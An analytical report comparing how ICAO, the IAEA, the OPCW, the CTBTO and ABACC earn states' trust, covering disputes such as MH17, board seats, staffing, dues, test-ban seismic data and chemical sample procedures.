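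In May 2021 controllers in Belarus told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board and recommended landing in Minsk. There was no bomb, but after the plane landed, Belarusian police arrested a passenger, the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich. The Council asked the secretariat to investigate. In their first report, in January 2022, the investigators concluded that the threat was deliberately false but did not establish who was behind it. They had been unable to interview the controller who handled the flight. He later gave evidence abroad, and in July 2022, after a revised report, the Council condemned the Belarusian government.

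Russia lost its Council seat that October, when too few states voted for it after its invasion of Ukraine. It failed to win the seat back in 2025. Council seats, unlike audit scores, depend on how much support a state has in the Assembly.

The largest dispute concerns Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a surface-to-air missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands asked the ICAO Council to rule that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia took part until 2024, then withdrew, accusing the majority of bias, according to Kommersant's *МИД России: Москва будет добиваться отмены решения по рейсу MH17* (2026). In May 2025 the Council found the claims "well founded in fact and in law", as ICAO put it. This was the Council's first decision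 on the merits of a dispute between member states.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in September 2025. According to AP (2025), Russia contested everything from the Council's jurisdiction to its findings of fact. *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that Russia argued in its application that the convention does not apply to armed conflict and that investigators disregarded Russian evidence. Article 89 does leave states freedom of action in war. In *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, Pezzano (2026) examines whether a state that started the war can rely on it.

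Russia's political complaint is more precise than the usual charge of bias. Its foreign ministry argued in July 2026 that Council members "aren't independent justices or arbitrators" but representatives of states, and that they had "rubber-stamped" an investigation by countries hostile to Russia (TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*). The ministry is right that Council members represent states. In an opinion published by the ICJ (2020), one of the court's judges also stressed how little the Council resembles a court, since much of its work is administrative. The convention's one safeguard is that a party to a dispute cannot vote on it, so Australia had to abstain although it held a seat.

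None of this shows that the Council was wrong about the missile. In 2022 a Dutch criminal court had already convicted three men over the shooting-down, and Russia had sat for decades on a Council whose members were chosen in the same way. In November 2026 Russia's foreign ministry extended the accusation of bias to the investigators and courts, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Any body that found against Russia would probably have faced the same charge.

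Other governments have also challenged the Council. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates disputed its right to hear Qatar's complaints about their 2017 airspace closure. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) records that the court rejected their appeal. In April 2025, Iran appealed against a Council decision in a case brought by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain over the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in 2020. The ban on shooting at airliners applies to every member, so these states cannot easily call the rule unequal, and they object instead to who applies it and whether it covers their case.

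### Design or shared interest

Iran and Russia have dealt very differently with ICAO's auditors, but both were willing to deal with its technical staff while fighting its Council or other international inspectors. Iran hosted a full audit in August and September 2022, a few months after removing IAEA cameras from its nuclear sites. ICAO sent Russia a mandatory request for information in spring 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine. ICAO counts all four such requests between 2022 and 2024 as satisfactorily closed, although Russia still had its unresolved safety concern at the end of that period.

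This does not show that equal treatment persuaded the states. A safety audit also threatens a government far less than a nuclear inspection or a ruling on a downed airliner. Every country's citizens travel on foreign airlines and want them to be safe, and a list of untrained inspectors reveals little about a country's defences.

The FAA's assessments help separate the two explanations because they cover the same subject as ICAO's audits, but only one state conducts them. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said that American airlines would benefit. Mexican officials had less reason to suspect ICAO of favoring those airlines, since its auditors have no airline to protect and also examine the United States. The shared interest in safe flights was the same in both cases, so the design of ICAO's audits seems to matter. Equal treatment is only part of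 that design. Governments also lend ICAO many of its auditors, and 31 states did so for short periods between 2022 and 2024.

Since 2002 ICAO has also run a separate audit programme that checks how well states protect airports and aircraft from attack. Because the results could help a terrorist, ICAO posts serious concerns on a secure portal. States asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the security audits planned between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period they postponed ten safety activities, while ICAO completed 97. Governments thus seem less willing to host auditors who look at their vulnerabilities, even when the programme covers every state. But the evidence is thin, because a late request may only mean that officials were not ready, and safety postponements were proportionally higher in 2025, at 7 against 20 completed activities.

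Of the states that gave ICAO feedback on its audits between 2022 and 2024, 94 per cent were satisfied. The figure leaves out states that did not reply, and a government may avoid criticising an organisation that will audit it again.

Governments probably let the auditors in mainly out of shared interest. Equal treatment matters more once the result is bad, because it makes the result harder to dismiss as a rival's work. Thailand's adverse finding, for example, was expensive. In 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern there, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The remedy was within the government's power and left the country with safer airlines. By contrast, Russia could not satisfy the ICAO Council over the downing of flight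 MH17 without accepting responsibility for 298 deaths.

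## Shared control or distance from states: boards, staff and money

Two opposing accounts of why states see a body as neutral could explain Russia's attacks on the ICAO Council. One is that states trust a body they help to run, so Russia stopped trusting the Council when it lost its seat. The other is that states trust a body only if no government can steer it, a condition that a council made up of governments can never meet.

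The founders of the IAEA and the OPCW tried to combine shared control with distance from states. Member states share control of the governing body through seats and votes, while the rules on staff and money are meant to keep each state from influencing the inspectors.

### Seats for the most advanced

Governments were arguing about the IAEA's Board before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations from the agency's archives. A 1955 American draft proposed 16 seats, ten of them reserved for states that supplied nuclear material or technical help. Burma feared a monopoly, and India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Belgium, which then controlled the Congo's uranium mines, answered that the agency could not exist without the producers and that they had a right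 to seats. In 1956 twelve governments settled on 23 seats and eight regions, close to a list India had drawn up.

The Board now has 35 members. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced state in each region not represented among them. This produces 13 designated members, who can be designated again every year. The General Conference elects the other 22 by regional quota for two-year terms, and they cannot stand for re-election immediately.

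The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, all of whom serve two-year terms. The states of each region choose who will fill its seats, but the Chemical Weapons Convention sets aside some of them, as a rule, for the countries with the largest chemical industries:

| Region | Seats | Of which for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
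| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, in turn | 1 | – |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The technically strongest states thus hold about the same share of seats on both governing boards, 37 per cent at the IAEA and 39 per cent at the OPCW. But at the OPCW their neighbours choose them, while at the IAEA the sitting Board chooses them. Since 2015 Iran has complained about the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Iran has an obvious interest in discrediting the Board, but its complaint is largely right. Mayhew records that in 1969 the United States, which held one of the designated seats, called the states holding them "11 de facto permanent members".

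The technical test is also flexible in practice. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a much larger nuclear industry but an apartheid government.

Other governments have spent decades seeking seats on the Board. In 1961 the General Conference approved more seats for Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but then elected no African state. Britain suggested inviting two African countries to take part with every right except a vote. Some Board members called this "second-class membership", but Ghana and Tunisia accepted. By 1977 African states made up 23 per cent of the agency's members (25 of 109) but held 15 per cent of the Board's seats. In the 1980s the United States warned that a Board of 44 would struggle to reach agreement and might turn into a legislature. Five European governments replied that a larger Board would satisfy Africa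 and bring in more medium-sized states.

In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board to 43 members, but the change takes effect only once two-thirds of all the agency's member states accept it. Acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, or one a year. The number required rose faster, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, because new states kept joining the agency, so at these rates the change will never take effect.

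A member state must belong to a regional group to be elected, but no group has to admit it. In September 2026, twelve members still had no group. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and after hurried negotiations the Far East group let it in. Joining a group is harder for Israel because Arab governments said in 1998 that they would not accept it in the Middle East and South Asia group before a regional peace.

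This effort shows that governments value board seats. It is weaker evidence that a seat makes them trust the inspectors, because seats have other uses. India's 2005 vote on Iran, for instance, apparently helped it in its nuclear negotiations with Washington.

### Starting and stopping an inspection

How much a board seat protects a state depends on the voting rules, and the rules for inspecting on suspicion differ sharply. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members agree, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision, so Veland would need the votes of 31 other governments to block an inspection.

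The test-ban treaty instead puts the burden on supporters of an inspection, who must win at least 30 votes in its future 51-member Executive Council within 96 hours. Veland could escape inspection if 22 members voted no, abstained or stayed away. Findlay calls the chemical procedure a "red light" and the test-ban one a "green light". He adds that the IAEA's secretariat has more freedom than its counterparts under either treaty, since it can seek a special inspection without going to the Board.

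If states trust what they help to decide, they should find the green light easier to accept. At least 30 governments would have agreed that the suspicion deserved checking, so the inspection would look less like one rival's project. But Veland might equally conclude that those governments were siding with its rival. Under the red light, Veland can blame the accuser, but it can hardly blame the Council, whose members had almost no chance to intervene.

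Practice has not settled the matter, because the test-ban treaty is not in force and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first quarter-century, although several accused one another of violations. The convention's rules may discourage requests, since after an inspection the Council must consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one as well as whether the accused broke the convention. It can also consider making an abusive accuser pay part of the cost. Reviewing the accuser's conduct also gives the accused state some assurance.

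The accused state can also make its case, as it can at the IAEA. It receives the inspectors' report, can send its own assessment to every member and may take part in the Council's review. Findlay argues that a decision is more likely to look fair when the accused has had this chance. The nuclear deal that Iran signed with six powers in 2015 went further by giving Iran a vote, but no veto, on the commission that handled compliance disputes.

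A hearing matters less to a state if it is certain to lose the vote. The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and abstentions do not count. On matters of substance, the OPCW's Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. The referral of Iran in September 2026 received 23 votes from the IAEA's 35-member Board. Under the OPCW's rule, it would have needed 24 and failed by one vote.

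That comparison assumes the eight governments that abstained would have done so under either rule, but some might have voted yes if they had known an abstention would help Iran. The higher threshold protects an accused state from a narrow hostile majority, but it also lets 14 of the 41 governments shield a guilty ally.

### The inspectors' nationalities

The second explanation, distance from states, applies mainly to the secretariat. International civil servants swear to put the organisation before their own country. The oath gives the head of the organisation grounds to dismiss an inspector who takes orders from home, and gives the inspector a reason to refuse such orders, though it cannot remove the inspector's sympathies. But a foreign ministry can't see whether an inspector keeps the oath, so it may judge the inspector by nationality instead.

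The IAEA and the OPCW must both put competence and integrity first when they recruit, and then hire from as many parts of the world as possible. The IAEA's Statute also says that recruitment should take account of members' contributions to the agency, which gives a large contributor an argument for more posts. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such rule, but it restricts professional and clerical jobs to citizens of member states.

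Wide recruitment suits both explanations. A state that wants shared control will look for its own nationals on the staff, while one that wants distance will check that no rival has too many people there. For challenge inspections, the negotiators had to choose between the two, and they chose distance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the team may not include nationals of the accusing state or the inspected state. The accusing state may send an observer only if the inspected state agrees, although a refusal is recorded in the final report.

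Inspected states can also reject individual inspectors at both the IAEA and the OPCW. The OPCW sends every member a list of proposed inspectors, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state has 30 days to reject any of them in writing, with or without a reason. The state cannot remove anyone from the team once the OPCW has announced a particular inspection.

A government that has already excluded the inspectors it fears has less excuse for rejecting the other inspectors' findings. But few countries enrich uranium, so few produce engineers who know centrifuges well. If Veland refused three or four nationalities, it might exclude most of the inspectors who could understand its plant. The refusals would look the same whether Veland distrusted those countries or wanted a less expert team. They would also undermine equal treatment, since a country that accepted every inspector would face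 a more expert team than Veland would.

The same shortage of specialists leads secretariats to borrow staff. Both founding treaties require the organisations to keep their own staff to a minimum. Governments therefore lend the IAEA what it calls cost-free experts, who work for the agency while their own governments pay them. If the OPCW's secretariat lacks the right people to clarify a suspicion, its director-general can form a group of outside experts. Veland may doubt a borrowed specialist who is as honest as any permanent official, because it knows who pays the salary and where the specialist will work next. Inspectors on loan in Iraq in the 1990s gave governments good reason to worry about this.

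Tenure limits spread jobs among more countries and stop officials from becoming entrenched, but they also make staff more dependent on their governments. The OPCW employs most of its staff for no more than seven years, so an inspector in the sixth year will soon need another job and may hope to find it in a ministry at home. The OPCW's director-general can serve two four-year terms. The IAEA's Statute also sets four-year terms for its head but does not limit their number.

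### Dues and voluntary money

Both organisations get most of their money from compulsory dues, set on a scale based on the United Nations' own, under which richer countries pay more. The IAEA pays for safeguards largely from this common budget, which the Board and the General Conference must each approve by a two-thirds majority. A government therefore can't direct its dues to inspections in a rival's territory and withhold them from inspections in a friend's.

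Voluntary contributions weaken this protection. The Statute lets the Board accept them and decide, with the General Conference's approval, how to use them, but in practice donors often specify what their money is for. Suppose an inspection body collects 100 million dollars a year in dues, of which Veland's rival pays 25 million. Those dues fund inspections everywhere. If the rival then gives another 5 million for better satellite analysis of Veland's region, Veland will come under closer scrutiny than similar countries elsewhere, and it would have a reasonable complaint even if every analyst were honest.

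Compulsory dues create a different weakness, because a large contributor can stop paying. Members keep their votes until they owe two years' dues, so the rival in this example could withhold almost 50 million dollars, half the organisation's annual income, and still vote. A country that pays a thousandth of the budget could withhold at most 200,000 dollars, which is too little to matter.

### The United States, Israel and the IAEA in 1982

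The United States put such pressure on the IAEA in 1982. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha, which was under the agency's safeguards. At the General Conference in September 1982, Arab governments and their supporters tried to suspend Israel's rights as a member. The IAEA's Statute allows suspension only if the member has persistently violated the Statute or an agreement under it, the Board recommends the penalty, and two-thirds of those voting agree.

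The attempt failed. Israel's opponents then challenged its delegation's credentials, which required only a simple majority, and won very narrowly. They thus avoided the two-thirds rule, which protects a member from a temporary majority.

The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency and withheld its contribution, about a quarter of the regular budget. It came back in early 1983, after the director general, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

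It is hard to say how much withholding the money achieved, because the vote on credentials applied only to that session of the conference and Blix may simply have stated the legal position. But governments on both sides had reason to trust the agency less. Israel and the United States had seen a majority use a procedural vote to punish a member. Iraq had seen Israel keep its rights after bombing an inspected reactor, and the agency's largest contributor refuse to pay until it was assured of those rights. The inspectors had done nothing wrong in the dispute, and nobody had accused them of favouring Israel over Iraq in their technical work.

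The episode counts against both explanations in their simple form. Israel's vote in the General Conference, equal to every other member's, did not protect it from the majority. Compulsory dues were supposed to keep donors from steering the agency, but they worked only while the largest donor chose to pay.

### Alliances on the board, overreach by the staff

People who favour distance from states object that boards bring alliances into decisions and let states outside the NPT help judge states that belong to it. India has held a designated seat on the IAEA Board since the early years, and Pakistan has also sat on the Board. Findlay recalls that many of the first governors were scientists or heads of national atomic agencies who believed they could act for the agency alone. For many years the governors tried to decide by consensus. A state that has joined a consensus can't easily complain about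 the result, but consensus also gives every state friendly to the accused a chance to delay.

Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, warn that divisions on the Board can prevent a firm response to violations, and they describe the OPCW as polarised. They conclude that the success of arms control depends on the will of its members, whatever the type or structure of the agreement. But they are writing about whether states enforce the rules. A board too divided to act against a violator may still reassure an accused government, which knows that friendly members can delay action.

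The objection to distance is that insulated staff may exceed the mandate states have given them and intrude too far on sovereignty. Findlay accepts this risk, though he generally wants secretariats to have more autonomy. He also reports that the provisional test-ban organisation has, unusually, publicly criticised nuclear tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. None of the three had signed the treaty, which was not in force. Most governments also disliked the tests, but an Indian official could reasonably ask which states had told the staff to comment on countries that had accepted no obligation.

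The founding treaties combine shared control with distance from individual states by making the staff answer to many governments together. The article of the IAEA's Statute that forbids the director general to take outside instructions also places the office "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. The Board's 35 governments can therefore direct the inspectors together, though none may do so alone. A state that usually has a majority on its side gets both shared control and distance. An isolated state gets much less because it fears the majority, so it should want the staff to be as free of the Board as possible.

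Isolated states have mostly asked for member states to have more control over the secretariat, not less. Iran wanted more authority for the General Conference, where every member votes and where it may have expected more sympathy. Russia's demands in 2014 would have made the secretariat answer to the Board for the outside information it used. Both governments may have wanted weaker inspectors, and neither request proves that a larger share of control would have made them more trusting. Russia had inherited the Soviet Union's original seat on the Board and still did not trust the secretariat's choice of evidence.

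## Evidence that every state can check: test-ban monitoring, chemical samples and mutual inspection

In 2014 Russia complained that the IAEA's secretariat used outside information whose origin member states could not examine. The fifth explanation of perceived neutrality starts from such complaints and holds that a body seems more neutral when states can check its evidence themselves. If Veland's own scientists can repeat a measurement and get the same answer, Veland has less reason to care who took it, who paid for it or which country the inspector comes from. Inspectors also have reason to be careful if a hostile laboratory may repeat their work.

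To check evidence, a government has to receive it and employ people who can analyse it. The test-ban organisation has gone furthest in trying to provide both the evidence and the expertise.

### What the test-ban stations record

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these figures for the stations:

| Station type | What it records | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
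|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations in the ground, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Vibrations in the ground, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at half the sites, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |

The host countries own and operate the stations, so a host could in principle tamper with the readings. Digital signatures and satellite time stamps make tampering harder to hide. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the data go to Vienna and then to the member states in both raw and analysed form. Computers list seismic and acoustic events one, four and six hours after they occur, and analysts issue a corrected bulletin within two days. Radioactive traces take longer to detect, because the wind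 may carry them for weeks before they reach a station.

The test-ban secretariat reports the time, location and size of an event, but leaves each state to judge whether it was a nuclear test. Its staff therefore don't have to make the most contentious decision. They still choose which signals belong to the same event and which events deserve a closer look, and member states can check these choices against the raw data.

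### Repeating the analysis: North Korea

A member state can set up a national data centre, often at its earthquake institute, to do this checking. The secretariat supplies a free software package called "NDC in a box". In 2025 the package's program for analysing radioactivity was the same version that the staff in Vienna used. A centre can also add readings from its own stations, which the secretariat does not control.

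The basic method of locating an explosion is simple. Compression waves travel through rock at roughly 8 km per second and shear waves at roughly 4.5 km per second, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance:

distance = gap ÷ (1/4.5 − 1/8)

If the shear waves arrive 70 seconds after the compression waves, the source is about 720 km away. Distances from three stations give its location on a map. In practice, software compares arrival times at many stations and adjusts the estimated location until it best fits them. Analysts also use the shape of the signal to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong compression waves, while the slipping rock in an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves.

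The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea conducted between 2006 and 2017, according to *Nuclear Testing*, a tutorial from the American non-proliferation organisation NTI. Scientists outside the CTBTO could also study the tests. The Seismological Society of America's *Explosion, Collapse, Earthquakes* describes how researchers examined the 2017 test using regional stations, including a Japanese network. They could not put instruments at the test site, so they used North Korea's first test as a reference. Waves from two nearby explosions cross much the same rock on their way to a station, so small differences in arrival time show how far apart the explosions were.

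Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Fifty-five days after North Korea's test in February 2013, a station at Takasaki in Japan picked up radioactive xenon, and weather models traced the air back towards North Korea. Any member state could run the same kind of calculation.

North Korea's tests were an easy case for the network, however, because the government announced them and had no reason to call the detections biased. It had not signed the treaty, so it had no right to the data. The shared evidence informed other governments and did not have to persuade North Korea.

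### A disputed signal from China

The network faced a harder case in February 2026, when US State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling", or exploding devices in large underground cavities to muffle the shock. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

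Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the secretariat had at first reported no events that day consistent with a nuclear explosion. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, near Lop Nur, China's old test site. The statements are compatible because the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. But a suspicious government could have wondered why the wording had changed.

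Such a government could check the secretariat's findings for itself. NORSAR, the seismological foundation that serves as Norway's national data centre, made its own analysis and found a small signal in the same minute. The compression waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion, but NORSAR pointed out that earthquakes can look similar, especially in data from a single station. It could not confirm or refute the American claim, or determine the location precisely. The coordinates the CTBTO gave for the two events are nearly 60 km apart.

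Decoupling makes a firm answer harder still. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which estimated that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne test would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. Analysts can sometimes find explosions that small by matching new waveforms against recordings of old tests at the same site, and Kitov re-examined the day's data this way. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in the images.

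The United States, the secretariat and NORSAR agreed that there had been a signal at 9:18 and disagreed only about how much it proved. China's foreign ministry criticized Washington and had no need to discredit the secretariat, whose data did not support the charge. If the data had clearly indicated a test, China would have had more reason to question them. The next step under the treaty would be an on-site inspection, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States.

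### Members who cannot read the data

The CTBTO does not publish how many of its 187 member states analyse the data, but the available figures suggest that many do not. Its communications network reaches just over 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres. In 2022 the secretariat began a programme to help states without a working centre. By the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states to set up or revive one and supplied equipment to 19, and thirteen states had opened or reactivated the secure account through which members receive the data. Even a working centre may lack experts who can question a difficult result. Most members therefore probably depend on the secretariat's bulletins or an ally's opinion.

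This weakens the explanation less than it might seem to, because the United States, Russia and China are all entitled to the same files, and a secretariat that falsified a signal would have to deceive all three. As long as these rivals accept the data, Fiji has little need for its own seismologists. When they disagree, Fiji has to decide whom to believe, but it can ask a neutral country's experts to examine the same recordings.

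Members also need to trust the methods. In 2025 their technical experts approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the new starting point for the analysts' work. Another program, for reviewing signals, comes from the US national data centre, and the secretariat is still testing and extending it. Veland might well be wary of American software, but 25 national centres have tried this program and sent the secretariat their comments.

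Sharing data helps only if the stations send it. In 2024 certified stations delivered between 84 and 98 per cent of their data, depending on the type, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Some gaps are more suspicious than others. In August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting in the days after an explosion at a Russian missile test site, and their operators blamed communication problems. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* records Israel's complaint that some stations elsewhere in the Middle East provide no data. There are so many stations that others will usually detect a large explosion, but missing radioactivity readings are harder to replace because the wind may not carry the radioactive material past another station.

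### Sealed samples and unnamed laboratories

The OPCW cannot share its evidence as widely, because a few grams of soil cannot be divided among all its members. It relies instead on several parties handling the same sample under rules that make cheating difficult.

Suppose inspectors suspect a pesticide plant in Veland of making nerve agent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification rules, Veland's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch, unless both sides have agreed that the inspectors may take it. The inspectors analyse it at the plant if they can. Veland may watch, and may keep a portion or take a duplicate for its own chemists. If the inspectors send the rest abroad, they seal the containers and record everyone who handles them. This record, the chain of custody, is meant to show that nobody opened or swapped the sample on the way.

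At least two laboratories approved by the OPCW must analyse the sample. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, explains that each laboratory receives three unlabelled containers holding the real sample, a control and a clean blank. A chemist who wanted to fake the detection of a nerve agent could not be sure which result to falsify, and reporting the agent in the blank would expose the fraud.

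To keep its approval, a laboratory must take part in a test at least once a year, in most cases, and score three As, or two As and a B, in its latest three tests, according to the OPCW (2026). Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that Livermore's chemists receive six samples and have 15 days to find out which relevant chemicals, if any, the organisers have added. Under one of the marking rules listed in Atas's presentation on the tests, a laboratory fails outright if it reports a chemical that isn't there, which should reassure an accused government.

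If two laboratories each wrongly reported a nerve agent once in 100 samples, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so only once in 10,000. But if someone contaminated the sample before the inspectors divided it, both laboratories would make the same error. Laboratories also cannot establish how a chemical got to where inspectors found it. Governments have continued to dispute the evidence from Douma in Syria, although approved laboratories analysed the samples.

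Veland's own portion of the sample protects it only partly. If its chemists find nothing, other governments can't decide whether to believe them without asking a laboratory that both sides accept. The choice of laboratories therefore matters, but the OPCW does not reveal which ones worked on a particular case. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says this secrecy protects their independence. The secrecy makes it harder for governments or journalists to pressure the laboratories' chemists, but it also prevents Veland from checking whether both laboratories were in countries allied with its rival.

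The OPCW's approved laboratories have long been concentrated in Europe, North America and parts of Asia. Laboratories in the United States, Russia and China have all held approval, so the OPCW can in principle choose from rival camps. Governments in Africa and Latin America have had fewer approved laboratories of their own. Any member state's laboratory may apply. The OPCW now offers a preliminary competency test and pairs newcomers with experienced laboratories for staff exchanges. Progress is slow because applicants need expensive instruments and years of practice.

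The United States made an exception for itself in 1997, when the Senate approved the convention on the condition that no sample taken on American territory leave the country for analysis. The United States therefore needed two approved laboratories at home, and Livermore became a candidate for the second. Even if both do excellent work, a government that distrusts the United States would have to accept their results on samples from American plants.

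### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

A government may also want to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as a drug company's recipe or the electronics in a military laboratory. The convention lets states protect these through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It may limit the analysis of samples to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

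In Veland's plant, for example, the inspectors want to know whether a covered vessel has held nerve agent. Veland doesn't want them to see the vessel's design, but it can let them wipe the outlet pipe and run the sample through an instrument programmed to report only listed chemicals. This answers the inspectors' question without revealing the recipe for the pesticide.

A state with many sensitive rooms can let inspectors enter a few chosen at random. This method is more likely to detect a production line spread over several rooms than a single hidden flask. If a building has 40 rooms and the inspectors pick eight, they have a 20 per cent chance of entering the one room that contains something illegal. If the illegal work takes up ten rooms, the chance that they enter at least one of them rises to 92 per cent.

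The main weakness of managed access is that inspectors must know in advance what to look for. An instrument that reports only listed chemicals will miss a new poison, and the convention's lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020. Covering equipment also doesn't show that a state is cheating, since an honest state may cover the same equipment. Even so, managed access lets a government worried about spying admit inspectors it does not trust, because it controls much of what they see.

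### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to each other before they opened them fully to an international agency. In the 1980s both were developing uranium enrichment outside international inspection, and neither belonged to the NPT. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to verify this. *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures* (1997) explains that the agreement covers all nuclear material in both countries.

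Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check each other's nuclear plants through the two countries' joint agency, ABACC. The IAEA inspects alongside them under an agreement among both countries and both agencies. ABACC's *Our Work* describes courses in which inspectors learn to audit a plant's records jointly with the IAEA, using software that ABACC developed. *Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina* (Kassenova, 2017) reports that ABACC was inspecting 76 facilities by 2017.

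The operator, the national nuclear authority, ABACC and the IAEA therefore all oversee each plant. A speaker in *Afternoon Session*, a conference transcript from the Institute for Science and International Security, said that this arrangement was complicated because it had so many interfaces, but that it worked.

Mutual inspection lets a government see directly how inspectors treat the other side, which it can rarely do with IAEA inspections. Brazilians carry out the inspections in Argentina, so Brazil knows whether Argentina gets easier visits. Inspectors have reason to be thorough because their own country would be in danger if the neighbour cheated, and they have reason to be fair because the neighbour's inspectors can treat their country the same way. The same incentives could lead two friendly governments to overlook each other's faults, so other countries need the IAEA there as well.

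ABACC is weaker evidence that inspection creates trust. The presidents of Argentina and Brazil had already visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, and Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), writing from within ABACC, describe the agency as a result of confidence building. ABACC may have sustained trust that better relations had already produced. It also did not end secrecy, since Brazil shielded centrifuges at its Resende plant from inspectors' view.

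Other pairs of countries have also often chosen to inspect each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. Uppsala University published the paper, which came from an online research sprint. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among several countries, they did so under only about half, and international or outside bodies handled the rest. These bodies were responsible for 21 per cent of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications.

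Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when states are adversaries. That is plausible, but the number of members is a simpler explanation. If states inspected each other, two countries would form one pair, while the OPCW's 193 members would form 18,528, so a large agreement almost has to hire a common staff. The four-person study is also small and unreviewed, and several of its mechanisms often come from the same agreement. It counts who was supposed to inspect and does not measure whether governments trusted them.

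### Open evidence and secrets

The test-ban network can share its recordings because they reveal little about the countries that host the stations. Measurements from inside an enrichment plant could help competitors copy its design or help another country build a bomb, so the IAEA can't send them to every member, as the fifth explanation implies it should. AI tests that other laboratories can repeat may similarly expose a company's secrets.

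Even the test-ban data are open mainly to governments. Outside researchers need a contract to use them, and according to the CTBTO they may not pass the data on or publish them in raw form. At the end of 2025, 60 people in 13 countries had such access. A newspaper in Veland that wanted to check its government's claims about a neighbour's test would have to rely on those researchers or on public earthquake stations. Member states have also argued over using the data for purposes other than monitoring the ban. The network recorded the earthquake that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and tsunami centres in 22 states now have agreements to receive its data for warnings.

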